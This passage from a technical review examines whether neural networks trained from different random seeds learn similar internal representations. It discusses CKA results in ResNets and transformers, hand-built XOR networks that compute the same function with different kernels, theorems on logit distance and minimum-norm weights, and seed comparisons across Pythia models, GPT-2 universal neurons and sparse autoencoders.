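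All three studies trained their networks on CIFAR-10, so the amount of data cannot explain the difference between their results. The ratio of capacity to data could, because depth also adds capacity. The ResNets were also trained for 300 passes, compared with 100 for the networks of Morcos and colleagues. Since architecture, depth and training all differed, these studies cannot show which matters most. Widening the eight-layer network while reducing its training data would help show whether agreement between seeds eventually falls.

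The results are compatible if width increases agreement until one component starts to dominate, after which CKA mainly measures whether the same images dominate in both networks. They also fit the experiments of Vyas and colleagues, who found the clearest agreement in networks that saw each example only once. Those networks were far from the conditions that produce a block.

### Larger datasets and transformers

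Nguyen and colleagues also trained ResNets on ImageNet, but used them to compare predictions and did not publish heatmaps of their hidden layers. They limited their conclusions to large networks trained on relatively small datasets. Later studies found groups of consecutive, similar layers in transformers trained on much more data, though these groups seem to have a different origin.

Jacobs, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs*, found blocks of similar layers in a wide range of image transformers. They tested whether layers in the same block also did similar work in DINOv2, a widely used model that learned from unlabeled images. Replacing a layer with another from the same block preserved accuracy, while using one from a different block ruined the model. A simplified model that repeatedly applied only two distinct layers recovered 96% of DINOv2's accuracy on ImageNet.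 Randomly skipping layers during training made the layers more alike, whereas the random mixing in Shake-Shake had eliminated the block of similar layers in the ResNet. *A Smaller Transformer in Your Transformer* (2026) describes similar blocks in the newer DINOv3 and in a transformer trained with labels.

*How Redundant Is the Transformer Stack in Speech Representation Models?* (2024) found two long runs of similar layers using CKA, and found them again by measuring how much each input's nearest neighbors overlap across layers. A few very large activations cannot easily produce the second result, because the nearest-neighbor comparison counts every input equally.

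Layers in language models are also similar because each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total, so neighboring layers share most of what they contain. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, calculated how similar the layers would be if each one added something unrelated to what came before. The layers were more similar than this in 15 of 16 language models, and in all 16 after the largest component was removed from each layer. Removing that component from the ResNets had almost erased their block of similar layers, so the similarity in language models does not depend on one dominant component in the same way.

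None of these studies compared networks that differed only in seed. *Logic Before Language* (2026), which used language models trained from three seeds, comes closer. The pattern of similarity between layers within each model was nearly the same for every seed, with a correlation above 0.99. But this does not show that a layer in one model matches the corresponding layer in another. The wide ResNets also had a block of similar layers in every seed, yet the representations in that block differed between seeds.

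*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (Brown, Godfrey and colleagues, 2023) gives some indirect evidence by using unbiased CKA to compare Pythia models of different sizes. In the largest model tested, with 6.9 billion parameters, the middle layers resembled one another. They also resembled the middle layers of the models with 1 billion and 1.4 billion parameters, whereas the ResNet blocks had been unique to each network. The model with 2.8 billion parameters was an exception, as its middle layers were unlike those of any other model with at least a billion. Its architecture also departed from the family's general pattern, so the mismatch may not have come from its random starting weights.

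Language models have a close counterpart to dominant datapoints. A few tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes, produce extremely large values known as massive activations. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) found that in LLaMA2-7B these values appeared in the second layer and stayed nearly constant until the 30th. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found that one component held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of the ten language models it examined.

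Delisle and Tan also showed how such a component can make results appear to differ between seeds. They trained sparse autoencoders, which describe a model's activations as combinations of a few learned features, from several seeds on the same model. For GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features in one autoencoder had no counterpart in another. After they removed the dominant component before training, most of the top features recurred across seeds in all the affected models. The language model was identical for every seed, so the mismatch came entirely from the method of analysis. This shows that a dominant component can hide real structure, but it does not prove that the ResNets' representations matched across seeds.

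Massive activations might instead raise the CKA score between two language models. They tend to occur on the first token and on punctuation, according to *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025). *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that their direction within a model hardly depends on the text. If the same tokens dominate in models with different seeds, the first components will match, and CKA computed over tokens will be close to 1 even if the other directions are unrelated. Leaving out the first token does not always prevent this. Delisle and Tan found that it reduced the dominant component's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share remained at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

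## Constructed networks with the same outputs and different representations

Wide ResNets with nearly the same accuracy can have layers that do not match across seeds. Researchers can also choose weights by hand so that two networks give exactly the same output for every input but have almost unrelated feature kernels. One such pair proves that equal outputs do not imply equal representations, but it does not show how often training produces such pairs. That depends on the initial weights and how gradient descent changes them.

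### Changing the kernel without changing the function

Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, studied a broad class of weight changes that leave the function of a network with one hidden layer unchanged, and worked out how each one affects the hidden activations. Apart from reordering neurons, every change in the class amounts to adding, duplicating or scaling features, or undoing one of these.

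Adding a neuron has no effect on the output if its outgoing weight is zero, or if the contributions of several new neurons cancel out. Duplicating a neuron has no effect if the copies divide the original outgoing weight between them. With ReLU, the output also stays the same if a neuron's incoming weights and bias are multiplied by a positive number and its outgoing weight is divided by the same number.

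All three operations change the feature kernel, which is a sum with one term per neuron:

XX′ = Σⱼ vⱼvⱼ′

where vⱼ is the list of neuron j's activations. Adding a neuron adds a term, duplicating a neuron doubles its term, and scaling its activations by α multiplies its term by α².

For example, a network that computes "exclusive or" (XOR) on two inputs, each −1 or 1, should output 1 if the inputs differ and 0 if they are equal. Two neurons are enough, ReLU((x₂ − x₁)/2) and ReLU((x₁ − x₂)/2), each with an outgoing weight of 1. A second network could have these two neurons plus a third, ReLU(3x₁), with an outgoing weight of zero.

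| Input (x₁, x₂) | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Added neuron | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| (−1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The output is the sum of the first two neurons, so the third cannot affect it for any input. But adding the third neuron raises the inner product between the hidden representations of the second and fourth inputs from 0 to 9, and the network gives these inputs different outputs. Linear CKA between the original and extended networks is 0.54.

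Another copy of the original network has the idle neuron ReLU(3x₂) added instead. CKA between the two extended networks is 0.11, and it falls to 0.01 if the idle neurons have incoming weights of 10 instead of 3. The networks still compute exactly the same function. Theiss and colleagues built XOR networks in a similar way that compute the same function but have nearly uncorrelated kernels. They also built networks that compute different functions but have highly correlated kernels.

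### Why extra width allows more variety

A wider network can always reproduce both the function and the kernel of a narrower one, for instance by adding neurons with no incoming or outgoing weights, so the range of possible similarity scores against a fixed reference kernel cannot shrink as width increases. Theiss and colleagues proved that, for ReLU and similar nonlinearities, the range keeps growing until it reaches a limit that does not depend on the function the network computes.

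Neurons that don't affect a network's output can copy the features of any reference network with the same nonlinearity. If their incoming weights are large enough, these neurons dominate the kernel, and the two networks' representations look almost identical even if the networks compute unrelated functions.

Theiss and colleagues measured similarity as the correlation between the off-diagonal entries of two kernels, so scores can be negative. If the number of test inputs, P, is at most one more than the number of values in each input, the possible scores typically run from almost −1 to almost 1 for any reference kernel. A network with P(P − 1)/2 − 1 more neurons than the function needs is always wide enough for this range. For 100 photographs, that is 4,949 extra neurons.

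This weakens the argument that hard tasks have few solutions and so networks trained on them must learn similar representations. If developers use larger networks for harder tasks, the range of available representations need not narrow. Theiss and colleagues do not claim to have found every change that leaves a network's outputs the same, and deeper networks allow others that involve several layers at once.

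### Choosing the smallest weights

A preference for small weights removes idle neurons. Suppose a rule selects, from all the networks in this class with a given function and width, the one with the smallest sum of squared weights and biases. Any idle neuron in that network has incoming weights of zero, because nonzero ones would increase the sum without changing the output.

The same rule fixes the scale of the useful neurons. For a ReLU neuron, let w be the length of its incoming weight vector, including the bias, and a the length of its outgoing weight vector. Its effect on the output depends on the product wa. For a given product, the penalty w² + a² is smallest when w = a, so w² equals wa at the minimum. The neuron's term in the kernel is proportional to w², so features count in the kernel according to how much they contribute to the function. Splitting the neuron into copies changes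 neither the total penalty nor the kernel.

Theiss and colleagues proved that this rule leaves only one possible kernel, which is the same at every sufficient width, provided the features the function needs satisfy a linear independence condition. In the XOR example, the rule removes both idle neurons, and CKA between the two extended networks returns to 1.

But the rule only selects among networks that compute the same function, and different functions can fit the same data. Theiss and colleagues trained 1,000 two-neuron ReLU networks on XOR from random starting weights, and 296 reached almost zero loss. These fell into two families: 140 networks responded to the difference between the inputs, and 156 to their sum. Kernels from different families were nearly uncorrelated. The simplest members of each family have weights of the same sizes, so preferring small weights does not favor either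 family.

In this case, ordinary training produced the different representations. But the networks had the smallest width that can solve the task, and a wider layer would have room for both kinds of neuron.

### The linear precursor

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, had already proved similar results for linear networks, which compute W₂W₁x. In these networks, W₂ can undo any invertible linear change to the hidden layer. They described every pair W₁, W₂ with the lowest possible training error and found that most of these solutions hardly restrict the kernel. To illustrate this, they chose weights for which the hidden activations, plotted as points, form the shape of an elephant.

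Minimizing the total squared size of the weights gives a unique kernel. So does minimizing ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖², where the columns of X are the training inputs and the first term measures the size of the hidden activations. The two kernels generally differ, so networks that compute the same function can have different geometries if they minimize different quantities.

Braun and colleagues then asked what practical advantage might lead a network to one of these solutions. Random noise in the inputs increases the expected loss in proportion to ‖W₂W₁‖². This quantity and accuracy on new data both depend only on the overall function, so neither can favor one representation of that function over another. Noise in the weights, however, increases the loss in proportion to ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖² when the noise levels are suitably scaled, which favors one of the unique kernels.

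They tested this in ReLU networks with 1,024 hidden neurons, trained to recognize handwritten digits from eight random initializations. After training, they added idle neurons, or duplicated or rescaled existing ones. Without noise, the test error stayed the same. With noise in the weights, the error rose faster in the altered networks than in the originals, though the difference was smaller with duplicated neurons because the noise in the copies partly averages out. Simpler representations are therefore more robust to noise in the weights, but the experiment does not establish that training selects them for that reason.

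### Equal and nearly equal predictions

In some networks, exactly equal predictions do force the last hidden layers to agree. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* considers networks that give each label y a score f(x)·g(y), where f(x) holds the M activations of the last layer and g(y) is a learned vector for the label. The network converts these scores into probabilities, so for any two labels

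log p(y|x) − log p(y₀|x) = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀))

If two networks assign the same probabilities to every label, the left side is the same for both. Using M labels besides y₀ gives M equations, which determine one network's activations from the other's through an invertible linear map that is the same for every input.

The argument requires a diversity condition: the activations and the differences between label vectors must each span all M dimensions of the representation. This takes at least M + 1 labels. GPT-2 has enough, because its roughly 50,000 possible tokens far outnumber the dimensions of its representation. An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier has too few, with ten labels and hundreds of neurons in its last layer, and so do the XOR networks. Even when the theorem applies, it guarantees only a shared subspace in the last layer.

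Separately trained networks never make exactly the same predictions. A common measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(p/q) over labels, weighted by p, where p and q are the probabilities the two networks assign to each label. The paper proves that two networks can have a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero even when no linear map makes their last layers match.

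In the proof, each label has a vector of length ρ, and the activations for inputs with that label cluster in roughly the same direction as the vector. In two dimensions, the clusters lie around a circle. The second network has the same clusters in a different order, and its label vectors move with them, so each input still gets the same top label. Increasing ρ makes both networks more confident without changing the activations.

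| Length of label vectors (ρ) | KL divergence | Mean CCA correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

The networks continue to give the unlikely labels different probabilities. For a picture of a truck, one might rank "ship" second and the other "horse". When both probabilities are tiny, the difference barely affects the KL divergence. Two networks can therefore both have almost zero training loss and still have dissimilar last layers.

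Something similar happened in ten ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with only two neurons in the last layer. For every seed, cats were next to dogs and automobiles next to trucks, but other neighbors changed. In one network, trucks were between automobiles and ships, and in another they were between automobiles and horses. These two networks had almost equal test losses (1.19 and 1.18), but their mean CCA correlation was only 0.55.

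Their KL divergence was about 1.1, though, so their predictions were not nearly equal. The two-dimensional layer also exaggerates the problem, because each cluster on a circle has only two neighbors. In nine or more dimensions, ten clusters can all be equally far apart, and Papyan and colleagues found this arrangement late in training. When the clusters are equally far apart, changing their order amounts to a rotation.

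Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, showed that a stricter measure of closeness does guarantee similar last layers. They compared the scores themselves, known as logits, after centering them so that each input's scores sum to zero. If the mean squared distance between two networks' logits is d², the mean CCA correlation is at least

1 − d²/(Mμ)

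where μ is the variance of one network's logits along their M-th largest direction. A small KL divergence implies a small d² only if no label's probability ever falls below some τ, and even then d² can be as large as 4(log τ)²/τ times the KL divergence. For τ = 0.0001 this factor is about 3.4 million, so the guarantee has almost no practical value.

The difference also appears in trained networks. Nielsen and colleagues trained student networks to imitate a teacher on CIFAR-100, with 50 neurons in the last layer. Students trained to minimize KL divergence had a mean CCA correlation of 0.52 with the teacher, compared with 0.76 for students trained to minimize the squared difference in logits. Their accuracies were similar, at 48% and 49%.

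### Width and closeness in trained networks

*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* also tested whether wider networks make more similar predictions. The task was to classify points in a plane by their angle into 4, 6, 10 or 18 classes, each made up of two opposite slices of a circle. The networks had three fully connected layers of width 16, 32, 64, 128 or 256 and a two-dimensional final representation. Each setting used 20 seeds.

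The researchers measured the distance between networks' predictions using differences between log probabilities, which reflect disagreements about unlikely labels. For every number of classes tested, the average distance and its spread both fell as width increased, and the final representations became more similar.

The representations being compared had the same size at every width, so extra neurons could not raise the similarity score by chance. However, wider networks may have had more similar representations because they had learned the task better. The analysis included only networks with over 90% accuracy, and narrow networks missed this threshold more often. With six classes, 16 of the 20 networks passed at width 16 and all 20 at width 256. With 18 classes, too few passed at widths 16 and 32 for a comparison, and only 10 passed at width 64.

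### Why training leaves most of the possibilities unused

Wider networks can vary more while computing the same function, but in most width sweeps the wider trained networks varied less. Random initialization gives neurons many different directions, so their contributions average out in a very wide layer. Similarly, a thousand coin tosses have far more possible outcomes than ten, but the proportion of heads is more predictable. The idle neurons in the XOR example changed the kernel so much because their weights were large and pointed in a chosen direction.

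The size of the initial weights may matter too. If they are small, neurons that training does not use stay almost inactive. Braun and colleagues started their digit networks with small weights and obtained kernels that reflected the digit classes. But their noise tests measured only errors, so they don't show whether the eight initializations led to the same kernel.

Weight decay favors small weights, and gradient descent may do so even without it. Experiments by Ito and colleagues provide some indirect support for this explanation, since their wide networks had few very active neurons when trained with strong weight decay. However, the uniqueness theorems describe weights at the exact minimum, and neither Braun and colleagues nor Theiss and colleagues tested how close trained networks come to it.

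Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, proposed a different bias. Because stochastic gradient descent takes steps of finite size on random examples, it approximately minimizes

average loss + η × average squared gradient

where η is the learning rate and the gradients are those of individual examples. Ziyin and Chuang studied deep linear networks placed between fixed layers. Most weights that minimize the ordinary loss give unrelated kernels. But when they chose, among those weights, the ones with the smallest average squared gradient, the kernels of any two layers in any two networks were proportional, even if the networks had different widths, depths and starting weights.

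The proof assumes that the training targets contain random errors unrelated to the inputs, and it does not show that training reaches the required minimum. Ziyin and Chuang also point out that weight decay balances the layers differently from the gradient term, so the two biases often pull toward different solutions.

Neither bias explains why agreement should increase with width. Ziyin and Chuang's theorem holds at any width large enough to represent the target function, and the minimum-norm kernel of Theiss and colleagues does not change as the layer widens. Either bias could produce the trend only if wider networks came closer to the ideal solution or learned more similar functions. The experiment with points in a plane suggests that small networks do learn more similar functions as they widen, but it did not vary weight decay or the size of the initial weights, so it cannot connect the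 trend to either bias.

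## Language models trained with several seeds

Studies of language models seldom isolate width, because developers usually increase width and depth together when they make larger models. In the open Pythia family, for example, the models with 14, 31 and 70 million parameters all have six layers, with widths of 128, 256 and 512, so they differ almost only in width. But the model with 160 million parameters has 12 layers and a width of 768, and the one with 410 million has 24 layers and a width of 1,024, so a trend across all five sizes could come from either depth or width.

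Training a language model is expensive, so few model families include several seeds per size. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine runs to the original Pythia run at each of five model sizes, for a total of ten seeds per size. Each run lasted 143,000 training steps and covered about 300 billion tokens of mostly English text. The seed determined both the starting weights and how documents were grouped into batches.

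### Agreement between outputs

van der Wal and colleagues gave the models multiple-choice questions and compared each new run's answers with those of the original run of the same size. They scored agreement with Cohen's κ,

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

where p is the share of questions on which two runs give the same answer and c is the share expected by chance. On two sets of science questions, κ peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. If each question has four equally common answers, two runs gave the same answer about 78% of the time at the peak and 63% later.

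Agreement between the models peaked before most of the improvement in accuracy, when they still answered many questions wrong. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that all the runs began by choosing the same wrong default answers.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared whole probability distributions instead of single answers. They took five of the ten seeds at each size and computed the average KL divergence between two seeds' predictions of the next token, at 4,662 positions in held-out text. Agreement changed in four phases:

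| Training steps | Agreement between seeds | Predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Hardly changes | Nearly equal probability for every token |
| 16 to 256 | Rises sharply | Follow the overall frequency of each token |
| 256 to 2,000 | Falls sharply | Begin to depend on context |
| After 2,000 | Rises slowly in larger models | Make more use of distant context |

The models' loss fell throughout, even in the third phase, so they were all getting closer to the true distribution of text while they diverged from one another.

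In the last phase of training, predictions from different seeds converged faster for larger models. For the smallest models, predictions ended about as far apart as they had started, but they had started close together because untrained models all give every token about the same probability. Seeds agreed well on frequent tokens and on function words such as "the", but on rare tokens they agreed less after training than before it.

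Van der Wal and colleagues identified two of the 410-million-parameter runs, seeds 3 and 4, as outliers with sudden jumps in loss and poor final accuracy. Fehlauer and colleagues included seed 3, which probably made the largest models look less alike than they normally are. This makes the trend with size a little more convincing.

The trend fits the decline in disagreement that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found in Pythia, but it is weak evidence about width because larger models also predict text better. Unequal accuracy causes the same problem in the image sweeps.

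*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) tracked the development of attention heads that attend to the previous token in Pythia models. Among models of the same size trained with different seeds, this development varied more at larger sizes than at smaller ones.

### Agreement between representations

Two networks can make similar predictions with dissimilar hidden layers, so these results don't show whether the representations are similar. van der Wal and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read seven kinds of information from the Pythia models' activations, including parts of speech and sentiment, and concluded that the representations remain similar across seeds. But they trained separate classifiers for each model, so their result shows only that the same information is available in every seed. The directions that store it could differ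 between seeds. They also measured angles between subspaces, but only for successive checkpoints of one run, not between seeds.

CKA directly compares the representations that models learn from different seeds. In *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), five models trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, had an average CKA of 0.90 between seeds. Two untrained networks had a CKA of 0.67, so not all of the similarity comes from training. All the models were the same size, so the comparison doesn't show whether width affects similarity.

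*Polymorphism Is Rotation* compared nine Pythia-70M models trained from different seeds by finding the rotation that best aligned each pair's activations. These rotations were statistically indistinguishable from random ones, and the nearest reordering of the axes was only about 7% closer to them than no reordering. This is plausible for a transformer's residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, because no nonlinearity acts on its axes one at a time. Methods for aligning transformer weights also use this freedom to rotate the axes.

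However, the best rotation between two unrelated sets of activations would also look random. The finding is evidence that the axes are arbitrary, but it doesn't show how well the rotated activations match. It also seems at odds with the pair of Pythia-160M models that Nelson and colleagues compared, where reordering alone left an error of only 0.219. That error might be low because a few very large components happen to lie along single axes, and matching those would remove most of the error.

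Bali and colleagues studied attention heads in small GPT-style models, with 50 seeds for most designs. They kept the width at 512 and varied the depth from two to eight layers. They matched each head to the head in the same layer of another seed whose attention matrices were most similar, using cosine similarity. In one eight-layer model, the average similarity was about 1.0 in the first layer and 0.70 in the fifth. The middle layers generally matched worst, and the gap between the best and worst layers was wider in deeper models.

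Even unrelated heads get high similarity scores on this measure, because attention values are never negative and the first token can attend only to itself. This may be part of why similarity fell as the prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens. The effect of depth still matters for interpreting model families such as Pythia, because if depth makes heads less alike across seeds, increasing depth and width together could hide a benefit of width.

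Bali and colleagues also tested weight decay, which the previous section gave as a possible reason for agreement between seeds. Adding it made heads clearly more similar across seeds in the deeper models and in all the attention-only models, and barely changed validation performance. But it had no major effect on the CKA of the running total. The experiment only partly supports weight decay as an explanation, because the uniqueness theorems are about feature kernels, which CKA compares.

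They found the running total more stable than the heads in every design. This comparison is hard to interpret because they scored one with CKA and the other with cosines, and a value of 0.9 may not mean the same thing on both scales.

*Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) compared profiles of the attention on each token in a document. Pythia models of the same size but with different seeds had an average agreement of 0.82. This average pools all 225 same-size pairs across five model sizes, so it doesn't show whether agreement changes with size.

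### Universal neurons in GPT-2

Besides attention heads, each transformer layer has a block of neurons with a nonlinearity, usually four times as many as the model's width. Rotating these neurons' activations would change what the network computes, so individual neurons are more likely to match across seeds than individual dimensions of the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output.

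In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) looked for such matches in five seeds each of GPT2-small and GPT2-medium. They recorded every neuron's activations on 100 million tokens. For each neuron in one model, they found the highest correlation with any neuron in each of the other four models and averaged the four values. They repeated the search after mixing the neurons in each layer of the other models with a random matrix, which approximates a rotation. If the choice of axes were arbitrary, real neurons would match no better than mixed ones. They called a neuron universal if its average correlation with real neurons exceeded its average with mixed ones by more than 0.5.

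| Model | Layers | Neurons per layer | Universal neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small | 12 | 3,072 | 4.2% |
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 3,072 | 1.3% |
| GPT2-medium | 24 | 4,096 | 1.3% |

The number of universal neurons also falls from GPT2-small to GPT2-medium, from about 1,530 to 1,253. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that larger models may have fewer universal neurons but leave the question open. Pythia-160M gives reason to doubt this, because it has the same number of layers and neurons as GPT2-small but less than a third of the universal neurons. Differences in training or architectural details evidently matter a great deal.

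The GPT2-medium data may also be flawed. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) left out one of the five released GPT2-medium seeds because of a known problem with it, but Gurnee and colleagues used all five.

The percentages depend heavily on the cutoff. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar test to GPT2-small at three points in training, with fewer tokens. At step 300,000, 11.3% of neurons passed a cutoff of 0.4, 5.7% passed 0.5 and 2.4% passed 0.6. The share at each cutoff had risen since step 100,000.

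The neurons that do recur match fairly consistently across models. For universal neurons in GPT2-medium, the correlation with the closest match in each of the other four models differed by only 0.105 on average between the best model and the worst. This partly answers the concern that neurons might match in one pair of networks but not in another. Universal neurons also tend to have recognizable functions. For 18 of the 26 letters of the alphabet, Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that responds to the letter by itself and, less strongly, to tokens that begin with it. Other neurons respond to the previous token, to position in the text or to topics such as medicine.

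Many of these neurons have near duplicates in the same model, including 105 that respond to the marker at the start of a text. The search allowed several neurons to share a partner, as in the semi-matching of Li and colleagues, so a one-to-one pairing could leave even fewer matches.

Nandan and colleagues report that silencing the universal neurons changed GPT2-small's predictions far more than silencing all the others. The others make up about 94% of the neurons, so this result would be remarkable if true and should be replicated.

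The small share of universal neurons is compatible with very similar feature kernels, as in the infinite-width examples.

### The missing width experiment

No 2026 study appears to have varied only a transformer's width and compared hidden representations across seeds. *Mechanisms of Width Scaling in Normalized Residual Networks* (2026) used six widths and several seeds, but it measured how often gradient directions estimated from training and test examples disagree within a network. The older Wikitext-103 experiments of Vyas and colleagues come closer, though they mostly averaged kernels over initializations instead of comparing individual seeds.

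### Network width and dictionary width

Research on language models also uses "width" for something else. A sparse autoencoder, the tool that Delisle and Tan fitted to language models, approximates each activation vector x of an already trained model as

x ≈ z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

where the directions aᵢ are the same for every input and only a few of the coefficients zᵢ are nonzero for any one input. Each direction is a candidate feature. The number of candidates, m, is the width of the autoencoder, also called the dictionary size, and researchers can choose it freely without changing the model.

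In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained autoencoders of several sizes from different seeds on the same embedding model, which turns texts into vectors. They counted how many features had a match in an autoencoder of the same size trained from another seed.

| Dictionary size | Matched features | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 470 | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 3,564 | 87.0% |
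| 32,768 | 17,856 | 54.5% |

The embedding model was identical in every row, so the table shows only how reliably the autoencoder finds the same dictionary and is not evidence that wider networks agree less. The number of matched features also rose 38-fold while the share fell. The autoencoders differed in more than dictionary size, since the largest used up to 64 features per input and the other two used 32.

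Peng and colleagues explain the pattern by supposing that the model has a fixed set of true features, some much more common than others. A small dictionary has room only for the most common ones, so every seed finds them. They prove that, under certain conditions, if the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as i^(−α), with α greater than 1, a dictionary of size m recovers at least a constant times m^(1−1/α) of the true features. For α = 2 this bound is proportional to √m, so a dictionary 64 times as large is guaranteed only eight times as many shared features, and they make up a smaller fraction of the dictionary.

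Other work also finds differences between autoencoders fitted to the same network. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that, among 21 autoencoders trained on each layer of a single GPT-2, reproducible features were more common in later layers. Standard evaluations may give little reason to prefer one autoencoder over another. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting values score almost as well on several tests as fully trained ones.

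Comparing two language models with autoencoders requires knowing how much two autoencoders trained on the same model differ. If only 54.5% of their features match, finding about the same percentage between autoencoders trained on two different models is no evidence that the models differ.
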